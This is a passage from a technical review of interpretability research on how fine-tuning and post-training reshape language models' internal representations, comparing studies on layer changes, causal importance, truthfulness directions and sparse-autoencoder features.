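Laubrock tested this by comparing scores for individual chats. The fine-tuned model's preferences had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the scores of a news probe fitted to the base model, and of 0.32 with those of a word-frequency classifier. With the word-frequency scores held constant, the correlation with the probe was still 0.63. The model's answers therefore correlated with something in the base model's vectors that the word counts did not capture. This could be grammar, style or a better representation of related words, and it still produced the wrong answer on chats.

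The experiment shows that a small set of labels can determine how a model uses what it represents, but it doesn't explain the original decline. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the official SFT model's scores of about −0.5 on the newspaper and textbook texts. The official training used far more data and updated all of the weights.

### Layers that change and layers that matter

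Researchers who compare a model before and after fine-tuning often assume that it learned the task in the layers that changed most. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

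They measured change in several ways, including how far each layer's attention pattern had shifted. For causal importance, they used edge attribution patching, which scores every connection from a component u to a later component v:

S(u→v) = | mean of (∇L · Δa) |

Δa is the change in v's input when u receives a corrupted version of the text, such as "a sometimes tedious film" with "tedious" masked. ∇L is how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer depends on that input. The score is high if the connection carries information needed for the answer, whether or not fine-tuning changed the connection.

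The 400 highest-scoring connections preserved at least 90% of a model's performance on their own, and they were concentrated in a few layers. These were often not the layers whose attention had changed most, and Li and colleagues describe the correlation between change and importance as weak. To check the scores, they replaced the signals on these 400 connections with corrupted ones. In the settings tested, this cut performance by 79 to 86%, while doing the same to 400 random connections cut it by 44 to 67%. The chosen connections clearly matter more, but the intervention is itself disruptive, since corrupting random connections also had a large effect.

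We would expect a weak correlation if fine-tuning builds on existing abilities. A layer that already recognises sentiment words can be essential for classifying reviews even if fine-tuning doesn't change it. Laubrock's stitching results are consistent with this. Li and colleagues found that the vectors changed most near the end of the network, yet for authorship the first few layers of OLMo 2 and Apertus could carry the effect of SFT.

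Li and colleagues also applied each model's output layer to the vectors of its earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. This recovered more correct answers after fine-tuning, mainly from the later of these layers, and they conclude that those layers contained more information about the task. But the logit lens finds only information in the form the output layer uses, so it would also recover more correct answers if fine-tuning put the same information into that form at an earlier layer.

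Two models can change by the same amount but perform differently. In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) fine-tuned one embedding model in two ways on the same text collection. Both versions had a CKA of about 0.83. Contrastive training preserved the model's ability to find relevant documents, while training it to predict masked words lowered its search score by about 10 points.

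### Does post-training add knowledge?

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that post-training adds little knowledge. In Zhou and colleagues' 2023 version, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of its answers. Laubrock cites work showing that a suitable prompt or a few examples can make a base model behave much like an assistant. Against the hypothesis, one group found that the gains from post-training keep growing with the amount of data.

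Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for direct evidence inside Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They took pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", ran the model on the false statement, and replaced one vector at a time with the corresponding vector from the true statement. At each layer and token, they recorded

M = log [ P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") ]

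A high value means the inserted vector carries information that makes the model treat the false statement as true. The averages form a map of where the model processes such facts. In Llama, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.979 to 0.998 across seven datasets.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. The tokens before the city's name have the same vectors in both statements, so swapping them has no effect in any model. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of the range of values to zero before correlating the maps. More importantly, the maps record where a model processes facts, not which facts it holds. A model trained to place Paris in Italy could store that error at the same tokens and layers.

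Du and colleagues' exchanges of vectors between models are more informative. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but vectors from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training preserves the old representations of knowledge and also develops new ones. The failures may instead occur because post-training puts the same facts in a new format that the base model's later layers cannot use.

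They also compared "truthfulness directions", each computed as the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones. In Llama, a probe based on the base model's direction was about as accurate on the post-trained models as one based on their own, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also switched the post-trained models' answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" as effectively as using their own directions. This is causal evidence that post-training preserved something the models use to judge whether statements are true.

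However, these tests did not include the sets of negated statements that Du and colleagues used for the maps. Laubrock's results suggest that such a direction can encode whether two things belong together, and that its relation to negation can change during SFT. The two studies used different models, so they do not contradict each other, but "truthfulness" may be too broad a name for what the direction represents.

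Du and colleagues found that post-training changed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, and that the base model's direction had only a limited effect on the post-trained models. But learning when to refuse is a change in behaviour and need not involve any new fact about the world.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) conclude that fine-tuning makes such changes by recombining existing concepts rather than learning new ones. They used sparse autoencoders, which are like crosscoders but break down only one model's activations into features. Autoencoders trained on base models reconstructed chat models' activations comparably well, but many features became active on different inputs. Some features came to respond to harmful instructions in the chat models, and the researchers found by intervening that some of these mediated refusal.

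An autoencoder trained on the base model can describe the chat model only in terms of the base model's features, so anything new ends up in the reconstruction error. According to Tsatsos, that error was 7 to 8% higher for the chat models. Even if fine-tuning created no new concepts, it could still add knowledge. For example, a model can learn that a museum opened in 1931 by connecting its existing features for museums, openings and dates.

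The hypothesis therefore combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that post-training reuses representations the model already has. The transferred probes, the exchanges from base to post-trained models and the autoencoders all support this, although some of the probes may detect little more than words and topic. The second is that post-training adds few facts. Slocum and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can implant claims when the training documents repeat them often enough, so the second claim can hold only for the data that developers normally use.

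Du and colleagues came closest to testing the second claim with 55 pairs of statements drawn from facts in the SFT data. The maps again matched almost perfectly, but the base model may have known those facts already. A stronger test would use facts from the SFT data that the base model gets wrong and the post-trained model gets right. If a probe on the base model could already separate true statements of these facts from false ones, post-training would have changed only whether the model expresses the facts.

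Laubrock's results also show that knowledge and expression are hard to distinguish. Apertus gained most of its ability to judge negated statements through changes at the positions after the statement, which fits a change in expression. OLMo 2 gained much of this ability through a new representation of the statement itself, even though a probe could already read the correct answers from its base model.
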